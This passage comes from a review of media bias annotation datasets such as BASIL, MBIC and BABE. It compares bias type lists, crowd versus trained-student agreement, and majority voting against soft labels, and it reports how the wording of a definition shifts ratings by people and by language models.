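Several teams have since drawn up finer lists. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (Lin, Li and Wong, 2023) copied BASIL's design for Chinese-language news about COVID-19, with 100 sets of three articles from outlets in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. *BiasScanner* (Menzner and Leidner, 2024) described a browser plug-in that highlights biased sentences and labels each with one of 27 types. The same two researchers later extended the list to 38 in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*. HierBias has four types: loaded language, framing, informational bias and source restriction. *You Are What You Read* (Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues, 2026) assigned types to whole articles instead of sentences, using 448 political articles in Hindi.

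| Project | Number of types | Who assigned them | When several types fit | Agreement on types (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 7 | At least two annotators with a journalism background, then an expert who set the final labels | All apply | 0.50 for lexical types, 0.56 for informational types |
| Menzner and Leidner (BiasScanner) | 27 | GPT-4 for training, the researchers for a test | One per sentence | Not reported |
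| *The Table of Media Bias Elements* | 38 | The researchers, for 155 sentences | All apply | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Not stated | One per sentence | Not reported |
| Trivedi and colleagues | 4, cut from 9 | Three of 14 trained annotators per article, by majority vote | All apply | 0.75 to 0.89 |

Lin and colleagues kept BASIL's two main classes, lexical and informational bias, but drew the boundary between them differently. They split lexical bias into exaggeration, stereotype, opinion and "ventriloquism", where a writer quotes an expert or witness to voice the writer's own view. Their opinion type includes speculation, such as a claim that a situation "is bound to continue to deteriorate". BASIL counts both speculation and slanted quotations as informational bias. The same sentence can therefore be lexical in one dataset and informational in the other, so pooling the two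 without relabelling would make the labels inconsistent.

Bias is also more common in the Chinese dataset. Its annotators found at least one type in 59.8 per cent of 5,012 sentences, compared with 20.3 per cent for BASIL by Lei and Huang's count. This is partly because Lin and colleagues had removed articles that contained only objective information, such as case numbers.

Omission, their largest sub-type with 1,569 sentences, is especially hard to label at the sentence level. The annotators listed the people and groups with a stake in each story, then checked whether an article left out any of them who appeared in a rival article. In the examples that Lin and colleagues print, the label is on the sentence in the rival article that supplies the missing view. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a detector trained on single sentences will learn to flag the sentences that supply missing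 views, even though those sentences may be fair.

### Types chosen by a language model

BiasScanner sends the text of an article to a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The model returns the sentences it classifies as biased, each with a type, a short explanation and a strength score. To train it, Menzner and Leidner joined random sentences from BABE into 100 mock articles. BABE's human annotators had already decided which sentences were biased, but GPT-4 supplied the types and strength scores.

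In *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, Menzner and Leidner (2024) assigned bias types by hand to 133 biased sentences to test how well models could do the same. The model behind BiasScanner matched their choice 38 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 45 per cent of the time. Random guessing scored under 5 per cent, but a program that always answered "word choice", the type assigned to 53 of the sentences, would have been right 40 per cent of the time.

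Across the models, accuracy was 61 per cent for word choice, 6 per cent for insinuating questions and zero for projection, where a writer attributes motives to someone without evidence. The models sometimes invented types of bias that weren't on the list, even after fine-tuning.

Some of the "errors" were probably defensible. A sentence can fit three of the 27 types if it uses a loaded word to favour a party while presenting an opinion as fact. Menzner and Leidner concluded that "classes often legitimately overlap" and allowed several types per sentence in their longer list.

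*The Table of Media Bias Elements* examined samples from a pool of 26,464 sentences and added a type whenever a biased sentence fitted none of the existing ones. About 61 per cent of the pool were sentences that BiasScanner had flagged in texts submitted by users. These examples were real and varied, but any kind of bias that BiasScanner tends to miss was less likely to make the list.

They then applied the finished list to 155 biased sentences. Word choice was the most common type (58 per cent of sentences), followed by opinion presented as fact (37 per cent) and vagueness (25 per cent). The shares for all 38 types add up to about 342 per cent, so the average sentence received more than three types. Without a second, independent set of labels, we cannot know how many of these decisions another annotator would repeat.

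Every type was also supposed to be recognisable from a sentence or short passage alone, though Menzner and Leidner accept that cherry-picking is harder to detect without outside context. In one of their examples, a German newspaper reported a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. It said that half of those surveyed called ARD's programmes balanced and 22 per cent said they leaned left, but omitted the 19 per cent who thought that ARD was conservative. A careful reader might notice that the figures don't add up to 100 per cent, but would have to look elsewhere to learn what was missing.

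### What a longer list costs

The Hindi dataset is the best evidence that trained people can agree on types of bias. Its annotators agreed almost as well on the types as on whether an article was biased. Kappa was 0.81 for whether an article was biased and averaged 0.80 over the four types: clickbait (0.89), framing (0.81), omission (0.79) and selection (0.75).

There are several reasons not to expect this elsewhere. The annotators judged whole articles, so they didn't have to agree on which sentence was biased. Trivedi and colleagues had interviewed candidates to exclude anyone with a political leaning, given the annotators a detailed rulebook and discussed ten practice articles with them. This probably removed much of the disagreement that ordinary readers would have shown. After looking at 200 articles, they had also cut their nine types of bias to the four most frequent, which didn't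 include linguistic bias.

Even the rulebook leaves some boundaries unclear. Its examples of selection bias include using favourable statistics and omitting inconvenient ones, but withholding a key fact is omission bias. Trivedi and colleagues try to separate the two with examples. A report that covers only one party's event shows selection bias, but not omission bias if it includes the context needed to understand that event. They also use examples to separate linguistic from emotional bias. A reporter who writes that a politician will "flip" has used loaded language, while one who repeats a party's inflammatory accusations in neutral words, with no reply from the other side, may stir up anger without loaded language. These distinctions make sense, but annotators have to remember a lot of them.

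In the Chinese dataset, kappa fell modestly, from 0.59 for the main classes to 0.50 for the lexical sub-types and 0.56 for the informational ones. Most of the disagreement apparently arose before annotators reached the sub-types. Similarly, BASIL's annotators struggled to agree on where the bias was, then agreed easily on its target.

Two annotators can agree well on each type of bias and still often disagree on the full list. Suppose they agree on any given type in 90 per cent of articles, and their disagreements are independent across types. With *k* types, they will choose exactly the same set in 0.9 to the power *k* of the articles, which is 66 per cent for four types, 39 per cent for nine and 2 per cent for 38. Real annotators would do better on a long list, because most types are rare and both annotators would usually leave them blank.

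*BAIT* (2026) uses nine types, each a feature of a news article that triggers readers' mental shortcuts. Two annotators labelled 50 articles and reached an F1 of 0.75 when all their decisions were pooled, but they chose the same full set of types for only 36 per cent of the articles. Six leading language models came close to the annotators on the pooled score (0.64 to 0.69), but none found the full set in more than 13 per cent of articles. The models overused types with obvious surface cues, such as negative vocabulary or a quoted expert.

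Li and colleagues found a similar gap. HierBias scored 0.853 at detecting whether a sentence was biased, but its macro F1 on the four types was only 0.614. Loaded language was the easiest type, at 0.672.

Using types of bias can slightly improve detection. Li and colleagues' HierBias had an F1 of 0.853 on BABE when trained with types and 0.842 when trained without them. When Menzner and Leidner replaced a coarser list of types with their 27 definitions in the instructions to an ordinary GPT-3.5, its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.58 on BABE but fell from 0.35 to 0.33 on BASIL.

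The stronger argument for types is that a reader can check a label like "attributes a motive without evidence" more easily than "biased", because it refers to something specific in the sentence. This only helps if the type reasonably describes the sentence, and the type chosen by BiasScanner's model differed from its developers' choice more than half the time. Menzner and Leidner found the quality of the plug-in's written explanations encouraging, but left a formal evaluation for later.

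## The same sentences labelled by a crowd and by trained students: MBIC and BABE

BASIL's annotators read whole articles and settled their differences in discussion, which limits how much text a small team can cover. Sending sentences to a crowdsourcing site is cheaper, because workers there label them for a few cents each. The datasets MBIC and BABE allow a direct comparison between crowd workers and trained students, because both groups labelled the same 1,700 sentences.

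### Crowds that hardly agreed

Lim, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2018), in *Understanding Characteristics of Biased Sentences in News Articles*, collected 89 articles about the arrest of two black men in a Starbucks in Philadelphia. They used one Reuters report as a fairly neutral reference. Five crowd workers compared each of the other articles with it and listed the words that made the article biased. At least one worker tagged something in 826 of the 1,235 sentences, but three or more did so in only 173, and all five in seven.

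The mean alpha per article was 0.513, which is high for this field, although the researchers described the agreement as slight. Alpha for the whole collection, calculated from the sentence counts, is much lower, at about 0.10, if five workers judged every sentence and the counts include anyone who tagged any part of a sentence. Averaging article by article may account for some of the gap.

Two years later, the same group studied whole sentences instead of words. In *Annotating and Analyzing Biased Sentences in News Articles using Crowdsourcing* (Lim, Jatowt and colleagues, 2020), five workers rated each of 966 sentences on a four-step scale from neutral to very biased. The sentences came from 46 articles on four news events. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a close relative of alpha, was slightly below zero for all four events (−0.078 to −0.014).

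Lim and colleagues suspected that some workers were more sensitive to bias than others, so they merged the four grades into two. Kappa then ranged from −0.114 to 0.0004, which was no better. Sensitivity may still be the explanation, because a worker who calls nearly everything biased will disagree with one who calls nearly nothing biased, even if both would rank the sentences in the same order.

Färber, Burkard and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional Dataset Based on Crowdsourcing for Analyzing and Detecting News Bias*, asked crowd workers a more specific question: how far each of 2,057 sentences on the Ukraine crisis favoured Russia or the West. Five workers judged each sentence with the whole article in view. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was −0.05. It was a little higher (0.11) for hidden assumptions, where a writer presents an unjustified claim as generally accepted.

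Färber and colleagues also compared 220 workers from Western countries with 346 from elsewhere, leaving out the post-Soviet states. The Western workers' votes marked 6.1 per cent of sentences as biased and the others' votes marked 11.7 per cent. Of the sentences that both groups judged, only 0.44 per cent were marked as biased by both. Two groups flagging sentences at random at those rates would both flag about 0.7 per cent, so the groups differed over which sentences were biased as well as how many. But with five workers per sentence, each group's label often came from two or three people, so some of this difference must be noise.

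### MBIC: ten Americans per sentence

*MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021) doubled the number of votes and recorded who cast them. Its 1,700 sentences came from about 1,000 articles in eight American outlets, three on the left, three on the right and two in the centre (USA Today and Reuters). Ten of the 14 topics were contentious, such as abortion and gun control. The other four, including sport and student debt, were less contentious and served as a comparison.

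The researchers picked MBIC's sentences by hand, looking for examples of biased wording. They took most of the biased sentences from left-wing and right-wing outlets and used the centre outlets mainly for neutral ones. MBIC's sentences make up almost half of BABE, so a detector that recognises outlets, as distant supervision encourages, could have an advantage on BABE too.

The annotators were 784 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They had to pass a question on the instructions before they could start. Each then received 20 sentences in random order, with no information about the outlet or the article. For each sentence, they marked any biased words, then labelled the sentence as biased or impartial, and finally as opinionated, factual or mixed.

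Workers earned a small bonus for every word they marked that at least one other worker had also marked, and lost a little for every word that nobody else had marked. This discouraged random clicking, but it also rewarded workers for guessing what others would mark, so anyone who noticed a subtly biased word had a financial reason not to mark it.

A sentence received a label if more than half of its annotators agreed on one, and a word counted as biased if at least four people marked it. This left 149 sentences without a label. Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*, dropped these and kept 1,018 biased sentences and 533 unbiased ones. Kappa for the sentence labels was 0.21, which is low but clearly higher than in the 2020 studies.

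MBIC was the first media bias dataset to come with detailed information about its annotators, including their age, gender, education, English, politics and news habits. The only link the paper reports between these details and the labels is that annotators with similar politics agreed with each other more, especially if they were liberal. It doesn't report whether liberals and conservatives flagged different sentences, or whether education or news habits made any difference. Liberals outnumbered conservatives among the annotators, so where the two groups differed, a majority vote would tend to record the liberal view.

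### BABE: eight students, then five

Spinde concluded from MBIC that crowd workers struggle with the concept of media bias even with detailed instructions. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* therefore used labels from master's students hired and trained for the task. They studied data science, computer science, psychology or intercultural communication. All were in programmes taught entirely in English and had grades in the top 20 per cent.

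The training began with written guidelines that were much longer than the instructions the crowd had received. They covered one-sided framing, loaded word choice, intensifying adjectives and adverbs, and wording that makes a claim sound more or less credible. They also explained what not to mark as biased. "Abortion", for example, is a neutral word for a controversial subject, whereas "abortionist" is biased.

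During each student's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss the sentences they had labelled. Students handed in their labels before each meeting so that they couldn't copy one another, and then had to explain their decisions. The researchers kept only the labels that students could explain, and discarded one annotator's work because it didn't meet this standard. They also revised the guidelines several times in response to the discussions.

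Eight students labelled MBIC's 1,700 sentences, following the same three steps as the crowd. The team then added 2,000 sentences, again picked by hand. The full collection covers 12 controversial topics and 14 American outlets, with articles from January 2017 to June 2020. Five of the eight students labelled the new sentences, so all 3,700 have votes from the same five people. The researchers chose a panel of five as a compromise between cost and agreement, after testing smaller panels on samples of the votes.

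A sentence with eight votes was labelled "biased" if at least five students voted that way, and "no agreement" if they split four to four. Five votes could not tie. A word counted as biased if at least three of the eight students, or two of the five, had marked it. The researchers chose these thresholds by looking through the results.

The students earned 15 euros an hour and labelled about 40 sentences per hour. Each judgement therefore cost nearly 40 euro cents, roughly ten times the three or four US cents that Färber and colleagues paid their crowd. The whole job required 23,600 judgements, or about 590 hours at that pace.

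### What changed when the students relabelled the crowd's sentences

| On the same 1,700 sentences | Crowd | Trained students |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per sentence | 10 | 8 |
| Alpha, biased or not | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Alpha, opinionated, factual or mixed | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Labelled biased | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| Labelled not biased | 31.4% | 47.1% |
| No agreement | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Biased words | 3,283 | 1,530 |

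The students agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, but still not very well. If about half of all votes were "biased", two crowd workers would disagree on roughly 39 per cent of sentences and two students on roughly 30 per cent.

The students also used the label "biased" far less. They did not apply it to at least 272 sentences that the crowd had called biased, and the real number is probably higher, since they may have called some sentences biased that the crowd had not. BABE describes the students as more conservative in their labelling, which is clearly true. It also describes their labels as better, but that claim rests largely on agreement between annotators, which can rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

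There is some reason to doubt it. The researchers who collected the sentences tried to choose more biased than neutral ones. The crowd's labels matched that aim, as Spinde and colleagues noted at the time, but the students' did not. Either the researchers picked many sentences that weren't biased, or the students missed some bias that the researchers saw.

The choice of labels also changes what a score means. With ties excluded, a program that flags every sentence has an F1 of 0.79 against the crowd's labels and 0.65 against the students'. When Menzner and Leidner tested several older language models on MBIC, Llama 2 flagged 1,539 of 1,551 sentences and still reached an F1 of 0.793, close to GPT-4's 0.823.

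Training identical detectors on the crowd's labels and the students' labels, then testing both against a third set of judgements, would help show how much the labels matter, but the BABE paper reports no such experiment. The F1 of 0.43 for MBIC comes from an older kind of model that looked for biased words, while the 0.804 for BABE comes from a version of BERT that classified whole sentences. Some later work contrasts the two scores as if the labels explained the difference.

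The comparison also does not show that expertise caused the higher agreement, because the students differed from the crowd in pay, guidelines, practice and group discussion too. Each student also labelled at least 1,700 sentences, compared with 20 for each crowd worker.

Hinterreiter, Spinde and colleagues (2024), in *News Ninja*, found that a much shorter course, a game lasting about 20 minutes, can have a similar effect. They paid 100 Americans to play it. After a tutorial on linguistic bias, each player labelled 20 sentences with immediate feedback and ten without. On 370 sentences from BABE, the players reached an alpha of 0.44, slightly higher than the students' 0.39 on 1,700 sentences. On 150 new sentences, the players reached 0.40.

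The first of those results is less impressive than it looks, because the game based its feedback on BABE's own labels. Players who learn to reproduce one set of labels will agree with each other whether or not those labels are right. The result on new sentences is more convincing, although the same feedback had already shaped the players' idea of bias.

### Where BABE's labels are weak

BABE stands for "Bias Annotations By Experts", and *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, from November 2026, still attributes the labels to "domain experts". The BABE paper defines an expert as someone with at least six months' experience in the field who can identify biased wording, distinguish it from merely polarising language, and set political views aside. The researchers admit that they can't guarantee the annotators set their views aside. The annotators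 were well-trained students, and a newspaper editor or a linguist might have labelled the sentences differently.

The weekly discussions may also have led the students to adopt the same habits. Students submitted their labels before each discussion, so it couldn't influence those labels, but it could influence later ones. If the group had decided in week two that "claimed" was usually harmless, all eight would probably have stopped marking it as biased. Alpha would have risen, and the mistake wouldn't have shown up in any later vote. The BABE paper doesn't report agreement before and after the discussions, so readers can't tell how much the discussions changed it.

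There is evidence that BABE's annotators tended to miss the same subtle bias. For *News Ninja*, three researchers with more than a year's experience in the field relabelled the 370 BABE sentences. Their labels matched BABE's on 83.5 per cent of the sentences and differed on the other 61. Hinterreiter and colleagues concluded that most of BABE's errors are subtly biased sentences labelled "not biased". One of these includes the words "hipster CEO is absolved of any responsibility to help uphold good cultural order". Both the game's players and the researchers called it biased.

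BABE's first author also co-wrote *News Ninja*, so this result doesn't come from a rival group. The three researchers could also be wrong, and they come from the same small field. But their result fits the earlier puzzle about the crowd. If the students tended to miss subtle bias, some of the sentences where they overruled the crowd may have been biased after all.

It also casts doubt on high test scores. Ghosh and colleagues' detector scored 0.926 on BABE. If the 370 sentences are typical, the detector matches the students' labels more closely than three experienced researchers do. This may be because it has learned the students' habits, including their mistakes.

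The selection of sentences limits what BABE can represent. Its articles come from a turbulent period in American politics, so it contains no later language and nothing on other countries' politics. The guidelines reflect that period, with "Chinese Virus" as an example of a biased term. Because the researchers deliberately looked for bias, 49 per cent of the sentences are labelled biased, a far higher share than in BASIL's ordinary articles.

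Majority voting hides how uncertain many of the labels are. The five students had an alpha of 0.40, and their votes overall were split about evenly between the two answers, so they must have disagreed on at least half of the sentences. With eight voters, 9 per cent of the sentences ended in a tie. The panel of five had no ties only because it had an odd number of members.

The disappearance of ties also explains most of the difference in how often the two panels labelled sentences biased. The panel of eight did so for 43.9 per cent of its sentences and the panel of five for 49.3 per cent, which BABE attributes to the panel of eight being more conservative. Without ties, the figure for the panel of eight rises to 48.3 per cent, so the two panels were almost equally strict.

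### How many sentences are in BABE

The BABE paper counts 3,700 labelled sentences and mentions another 1,000 that the team had collected but not labelled. Other counts have since appeared.

| Version | Sentences | Biased | Not biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABE paper | 3,700 | 49.3% (about 1,823) | 50.7% (about 1,876) |
| Menzner and Leidner, *Improved Models* | 3,673 | 1,810 | 1,863 |
| A public download, split into 3,121 for training and 1,000 for testing | 4,121 | – | – |

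Menzner and Leidner say they removed sentences on which the annotators couldn't agree. This is odd, since five people voting yes or no always produce a majority, and the BABE paper reports no ties for the full collection. About 13 sentences are missing from each class, so perhaps they were duplicates or damaged entries.

The download has 4,121 sentences, 421 more than the 3,700 in the BABE paper. The team may have labelled some of the spare sentences later, or the file may contain duplicates. The paper documents neither, and adding all 1,000 spare sentences would bring the total to 4,700. Anyone who trains on this version should check whether any sentence appears in both the training and the test portion, because a detector can get a repeated sentence right by memorising it. Their scores may also not be comparable with those in the paper, which used fewer sentences and split them differently.

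### Disagreement as noise

Majority voting makes sense if each sentence has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss. If each of five annotators is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. On this view, minority votes are errors and discarding them loses nothing.

Some disagreement is error. In the Starbucks study, only 25 of the 60 workers answered at least half of the test questions correctly. Careful training roughly doubled alpha between MBIC and BABE, and the players of *News Ninja* reached BABE's level of agreement on new sentences after a short tutorial. If explaining the task reduces disagreement, some annotators had probably misunderstood it.

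But voting removes only mistakes that annotators make independently. When most *News Ninja* players called a sentence biased, the three researchers nearly always agreed (precision 0.955), but the majority vote missed almost a third of the sentences the researchers considered biased (recall 0.69). Most of the missed sentences contained just one or two loaded words, such as "claimed". Adding more players who tended to miss such sentences would not have helped.

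### Disagreement as information

Alternatively, readers may differ about bias for reasons worth recording. MBIC's workers agreed more with people who shared their politics, which careless clicking would not produce. Hinterreiter and colleagues call agreement about linguistic bias a "cultural truth", a consensus within a group, and argue that a single majority vote may be inadequate when readers belong to different groups.

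The five students who labelled all 3,700 sentences in BABE reached an alpha of 0.60 on whether a sentence was opinionated, factual or mixed, but only 0.40 on whether it was biased. The same people answered both questions with the same training, and carelessness should have lowered agreement on both. So bias seems to be harder to agree on than opinion, even for people who have spent weeks discussing it.

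Majority voting can also erase bias that only some readers see. Färber and colleagues had chosen 90 articles, of which an expert considered 30 pro-Russian, 30 pro-Western and 30 neutral. When they took the most common answer for each sentence, only one article contained a sentence labelled pro-Russian, and none contained one labelled pro-Western. When they averaged the ratings instead, those counts rose to 21 and 18.

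Färber and colleagues recommend averaging for this reason. Averaging keeps more of the information, but much of what it keeps may be noise. Even with averaged ratings, the share of biased sentences in an article correlated only weakly (0.24) with the expert's judgement of whether the article was slanted.

### Training on the votes

A "soft label" records the share of annotators who chose "biased". If three out of five did, *y* is 0.6 instead of 1, and the sentence contributes this to the loss:

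$$-\left[\,0.6\log p + 0.4\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The expression is smallest when *p* is 0.6. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a sentence the panel disagreed on.

The effect also appears across many similar sentences. Suppose 60 per cent of trained readers would call each of them biased. A five-person majority will then label 68 per cent of the sentences biased. If 80 per cent of readers would call each one biased, the figure rises to 94 per cent. A detector trained on majority labels will therefore tend to have more confidence in a label than the share of readers who agree with it.

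A soft label based on five votes is only a rough guide to what readers in general would think, since a three-two split could come from a population in which 30 per cent object or one in which 90 per cent do. The share of votes also doesn't separate how strong the bias is from how disputed it is. Five people might all find a sentence very slightly slanted and answer "not biased", which gives it a soft label of 0. Another sentence might seem outrageous to two of them and fair to the other three, which gives it 0.4.

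A rating scale could separate the two, with the average showing how strong the bias is and the spread showing how much raters disagree. Menzner and Leidner propose scoring bias from 0 to 1, and *News Ninja* suggests that a scale would help with the subtle cases that players missed. But the 2020 crowd studies found that people still disagree when they use a scale. *Hate Personified* (2024), a paper on language models as moderators of hate speech, likewise notes that hate speech labels vary even on a continuous scale.

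A detector can also model annotators separately, with one output per annotator that predicts that person's vote. Users would then see "four of five would object" instead of a bare flag. BABE suits this well because each student labelled at least 1,700 sentences. MBIC's annotators labelled only 20 each, which is too few to learn one person's habits, but a model could predict the votes of liberals and conservatives as groups. Hinterreiter and colleagues propose a related statistical model that would account for annotators' backgrounds, experience and skill when combining their votes.

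*Media Bias Detector* (2025) presents a tool that tracks how American news outlets select and frame stories. It used people to check labels that a language model had already assigned, rather than to label independently, partly because high agreement is hard to reach when people judge the lean and tone of whole articles. This should produce more consistent labels, but people who see the model's answer first may simply accept it, in which case the consistency reveals little about the text.

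All of these methods require the individual votes. The version of BABE with 4,121 sentences gives each one only a single label and a list of biased words, but the researchers published the eight students' individual decisions on the original 1,700 sentences, and MBIC has ten crowd votes on each of those. If the same sentences divided both groups, the wording probably caused the disagreement, and a detector should learn to predict it. If the groups split over unrelated sentences, most of the disagreement is noise, and majority voting discards much less information.

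## One article under three definitions: the 2026 experiment

MBIC's crowd and BABE's students differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much the guidelines mattered. Wessel and colleagues tested one part of such guidelines, the definition of bias. They gave people the same articles, question and rating scale, and varied only the definition.

The team recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and picked 300 news articles from 39 left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Each participant read six articles and gave each one four ratings, from 1 to 6, for how far they agreed that it contained linguistic, gender, political or context bias. This produced 8,496 ratings. Context bias is slant from omitted facts, lopsided sourcing or needless emotional details, so it resembles BASIL's informational bias.

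For each category, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different research traditions. Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version with three. Each participant saw only one randomly chosen definition per category, because comparing definitions could have affected the ratings.

Here is an invented passage to which all three definitions of linguistic bias can be applied:

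> The council's crackdown on the riverside camp began at dawn. Forty tents were torn down, and a man's arm was broken. The camp's residents spent the night in a church hall.

| Definition | What counts as bias | In the passage | Mean rating, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | Adjectives, verbs, labels or metaphors that make readers like or dislike someone | "Crackdown" and "torn down" make the council look harsh | 3.77 |
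| Grammatical agency | Sentence structure that shifts or hides responsibility | "Was broken" conceals who broke the man's arm | 3.40 |
| Demeaning labels | Insulting or stigmatising names for people | Nothing, though "vagrants" instead of "residents" would count | 2.97 |

The researchers wanted definitions that could vary independently, so that an article could show one kind of bias and be neutral on the others. They only partly succeeded, because the word-choice definition includes labels. "Vagrants" would count under both the word-choice and label definitions, so the broader definition predictably produced higher ratings than the narrower one.

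### How far the definition moved the ratings

The gap between the highest and lowest means is 0.80 points, though the paper also gives it as 0.84, which doesn't match its means. The two means fall on opposite sides of 3.5, the middle of the scale. A team that split the scale there to get yes-or-no labels would probably call more articles biased under the word-choice definition than under the one about demeaning labels.

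The definition mattered less in the other categories. For gender bias, participants gave a mean rating of 2.33 when the definition was about who gets quoted as an expert, and about 2.0 when it was about stereotypes or irrelevant personal details. For political and context bias, the largest gaps between definitions were about 0.2 points, but still statistically significant.

Even for linguistic bias, the choice of definition explained only 4.4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Across all categories, two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by an average of 1.36 points, much more than 0.80. But personal differences tend to cancel out over many ratings, whereas a definition can push a whole dataset's average up or down, so even a small effect on each rating can noticeably change the dataset's base rate.

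Wessel and colleagues conclude that a definition's target matters but further explanation of the same target does not. This is right for three of the categories but a little too strong for linguistic bias, where the long definitions raised the mean from 3.24 to 3.50. Some of the long definitions may also have changed the target. The one for demeaning labels adds that the term "also covers" labels that reduce a person to one negative trait, and some participants may have read this as broadening the term.

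Participants' politics seemed to make almost no difference. After accounting for the definitions, the researchers could rule out an effect of political orientation larger than 0.10 points. This result is compatible with research on hostile media perception because participants read articles from both sides. A liberal who sees more bias in right-wing articles and less in left-wing ones can have the same average as a conservative who does the opposite. The paper reports no test of whether participants judged outlets that shared their politics differently from outlets that opposed them. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 0.10 limit applies to each step on its eight-point scale of political orientation. If it does, the most liberal and most conservative participants could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

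Ratings changed the most between definitions for articles that averaged between 3 and 4, except on context bias. This is partly arithmetic, since an article can average close to 1 only if nearly everyone rates it 1, which leaves little room for change. It is still a practical problem, because a small shift can change a borderline article's yes-or-no label.

### Agreement under a single definition

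Differing definitions don't seem to cause most of the disagreement about bias, because people who shared a definition also disagreed. In 15 per cent of cases, the researchers had two to four people rate the same article under the same definition. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias.

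Participants thus agreed most about political bias, and the definition had the least effect there. The researchers suggest that people already share a fairly stable idea of political bias. Participants' behaviour supports this, since they reopened its definition only 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for linguistic bias. Perhaps many ignored the definition and used their own. The low alpha for gender bias is harder to interpret, because most articles received low ratings, which tends to reduce alpha.

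The 0.17 figure shouldn't be applied directly to sentence datasets, because these participants had no training and judged whole articles, where two people can base their ratings on different paragraphs. BABE's trained students reached 0.39 on single sentences. It is unknown whether changing the definition would affect sentence labels more or less than article ratings.

Asking annotators how sure they are doesn't seem to solve the problem. More confident participants gave more extreme ratings (correlations of 0.42 to 0.45), and Wessel and colleagues interpret confidence as a sign of decisiveness rather than reliability. They don't report alpha separately for confident and unsure participants, which would have been a more direct test. Still, giving confident annotators' votes extra weight would mostly increase the influence of ratings of 1 and 6.

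Detailed guidelines may increase agreement between annotators more than a short definition does. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the group that used personal judgement, 0.15 in the group given a short definition and 0.78 in the group given full guidelines. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) likewise found that a definition alone moved people's opinions towards it without making them agree more with each other.

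This is consistent with the finding that length barely matters, because Wessel and colleagues deliberately kept borderline cases and counterexamples out of their long definitions to avoid changing the concept. Such examples show annotators which cases count. BABE's guidelines included some, yet its students agreed far less than Röttger's third group. Biased wording may be harder to define than hate speech.

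### How the question affects the answer

Wessel and colleagues used one fixed question, but earlier research had shown that the choice of question matters too. In *Do You Think It's Biased?*, Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021) collected 824 questions from 74 studies of how people perceive media bias and reduced them to 48. They then asked 663 Americans to each read one of 190 articles and answer all 48 questions on a sliding scale. To measure how much readers agreed on each question, they calculated the share of variation in answers that came from differences between articles rather than between readers of the same article.

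| What readers were asked | Variation due to the article |
|---|---|
| Whether the author opposes or supports the subject | 48% |
| Whether the article is biased against or towards the subject | 33% |
| Whether they agree that "This article is biased" | 22% |
| How biased the article is | 20% |
| Whether the article is false or factual | 13% |
| Whether the article will affect another person's attitude | 0% |

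Readers agreed far more about which side an article was on than about how biased it was. Asking about sides might therefore produce more consistent labels, but it would change what the labels measure. An editorial, for example, can openly argue for a side without using loaded words.

Readers also tended to rate articles as less factual when they found them more biased (a correlation of −0.72). Labels based on "Is this biased?" may therefore partly reflect whether readers believed the article. Spinde and colleagues kept 21 of the questions as a provisional questionnaire. They had only about 3.5 readers per article, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

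Even the layout of the questions can affect a trained detector. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone saw the same definitions, but the researchers arranged the questions in five ways. Annotators called 51.6 per cent of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0 per cent when they labelled a whole batch for offensive language first and hate speech afterwards. The researchers then trained a separate set of BERT models on the labels from each layout. The models' predictions on new tweets also differed, and for offensive language their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.68 to 0.90.

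### Why the models moved further than people

Wessel and colleagues also gave their rating task to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions, for a total of 28,800 ratings across the four models. The table shows the largest gap between the mean ratings under any two concepts.

| Who rated | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
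|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The models' gaps were about 1.3 to 4 times as large as the human gaps, except for Llama's on gender bias. Llama gave nearly every article a 1 for gender bias, which left little room for a gap.

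The researchers suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task. Someone asked about demeaning labels may also react to a loaded verb, which makes ratings under different definitions more similar. The models followed the wording of the definition more literally. The difference may also have a simpler explanation, because each model received the definition with every article, whereas people had to remember it or click to see it again, and usually didn't click.

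On this view, the models' larger shifts aren't necessarily a fault. If an article contains no demeaning labels, a rater who follows that definition should give it a 1. The human mean of 2.97 suggests that many participants were also rating other things. A literal annotator might suit a team that wants one narrow concept applied strictly, but it would be a poor choice for learning what readers perceive as bias.

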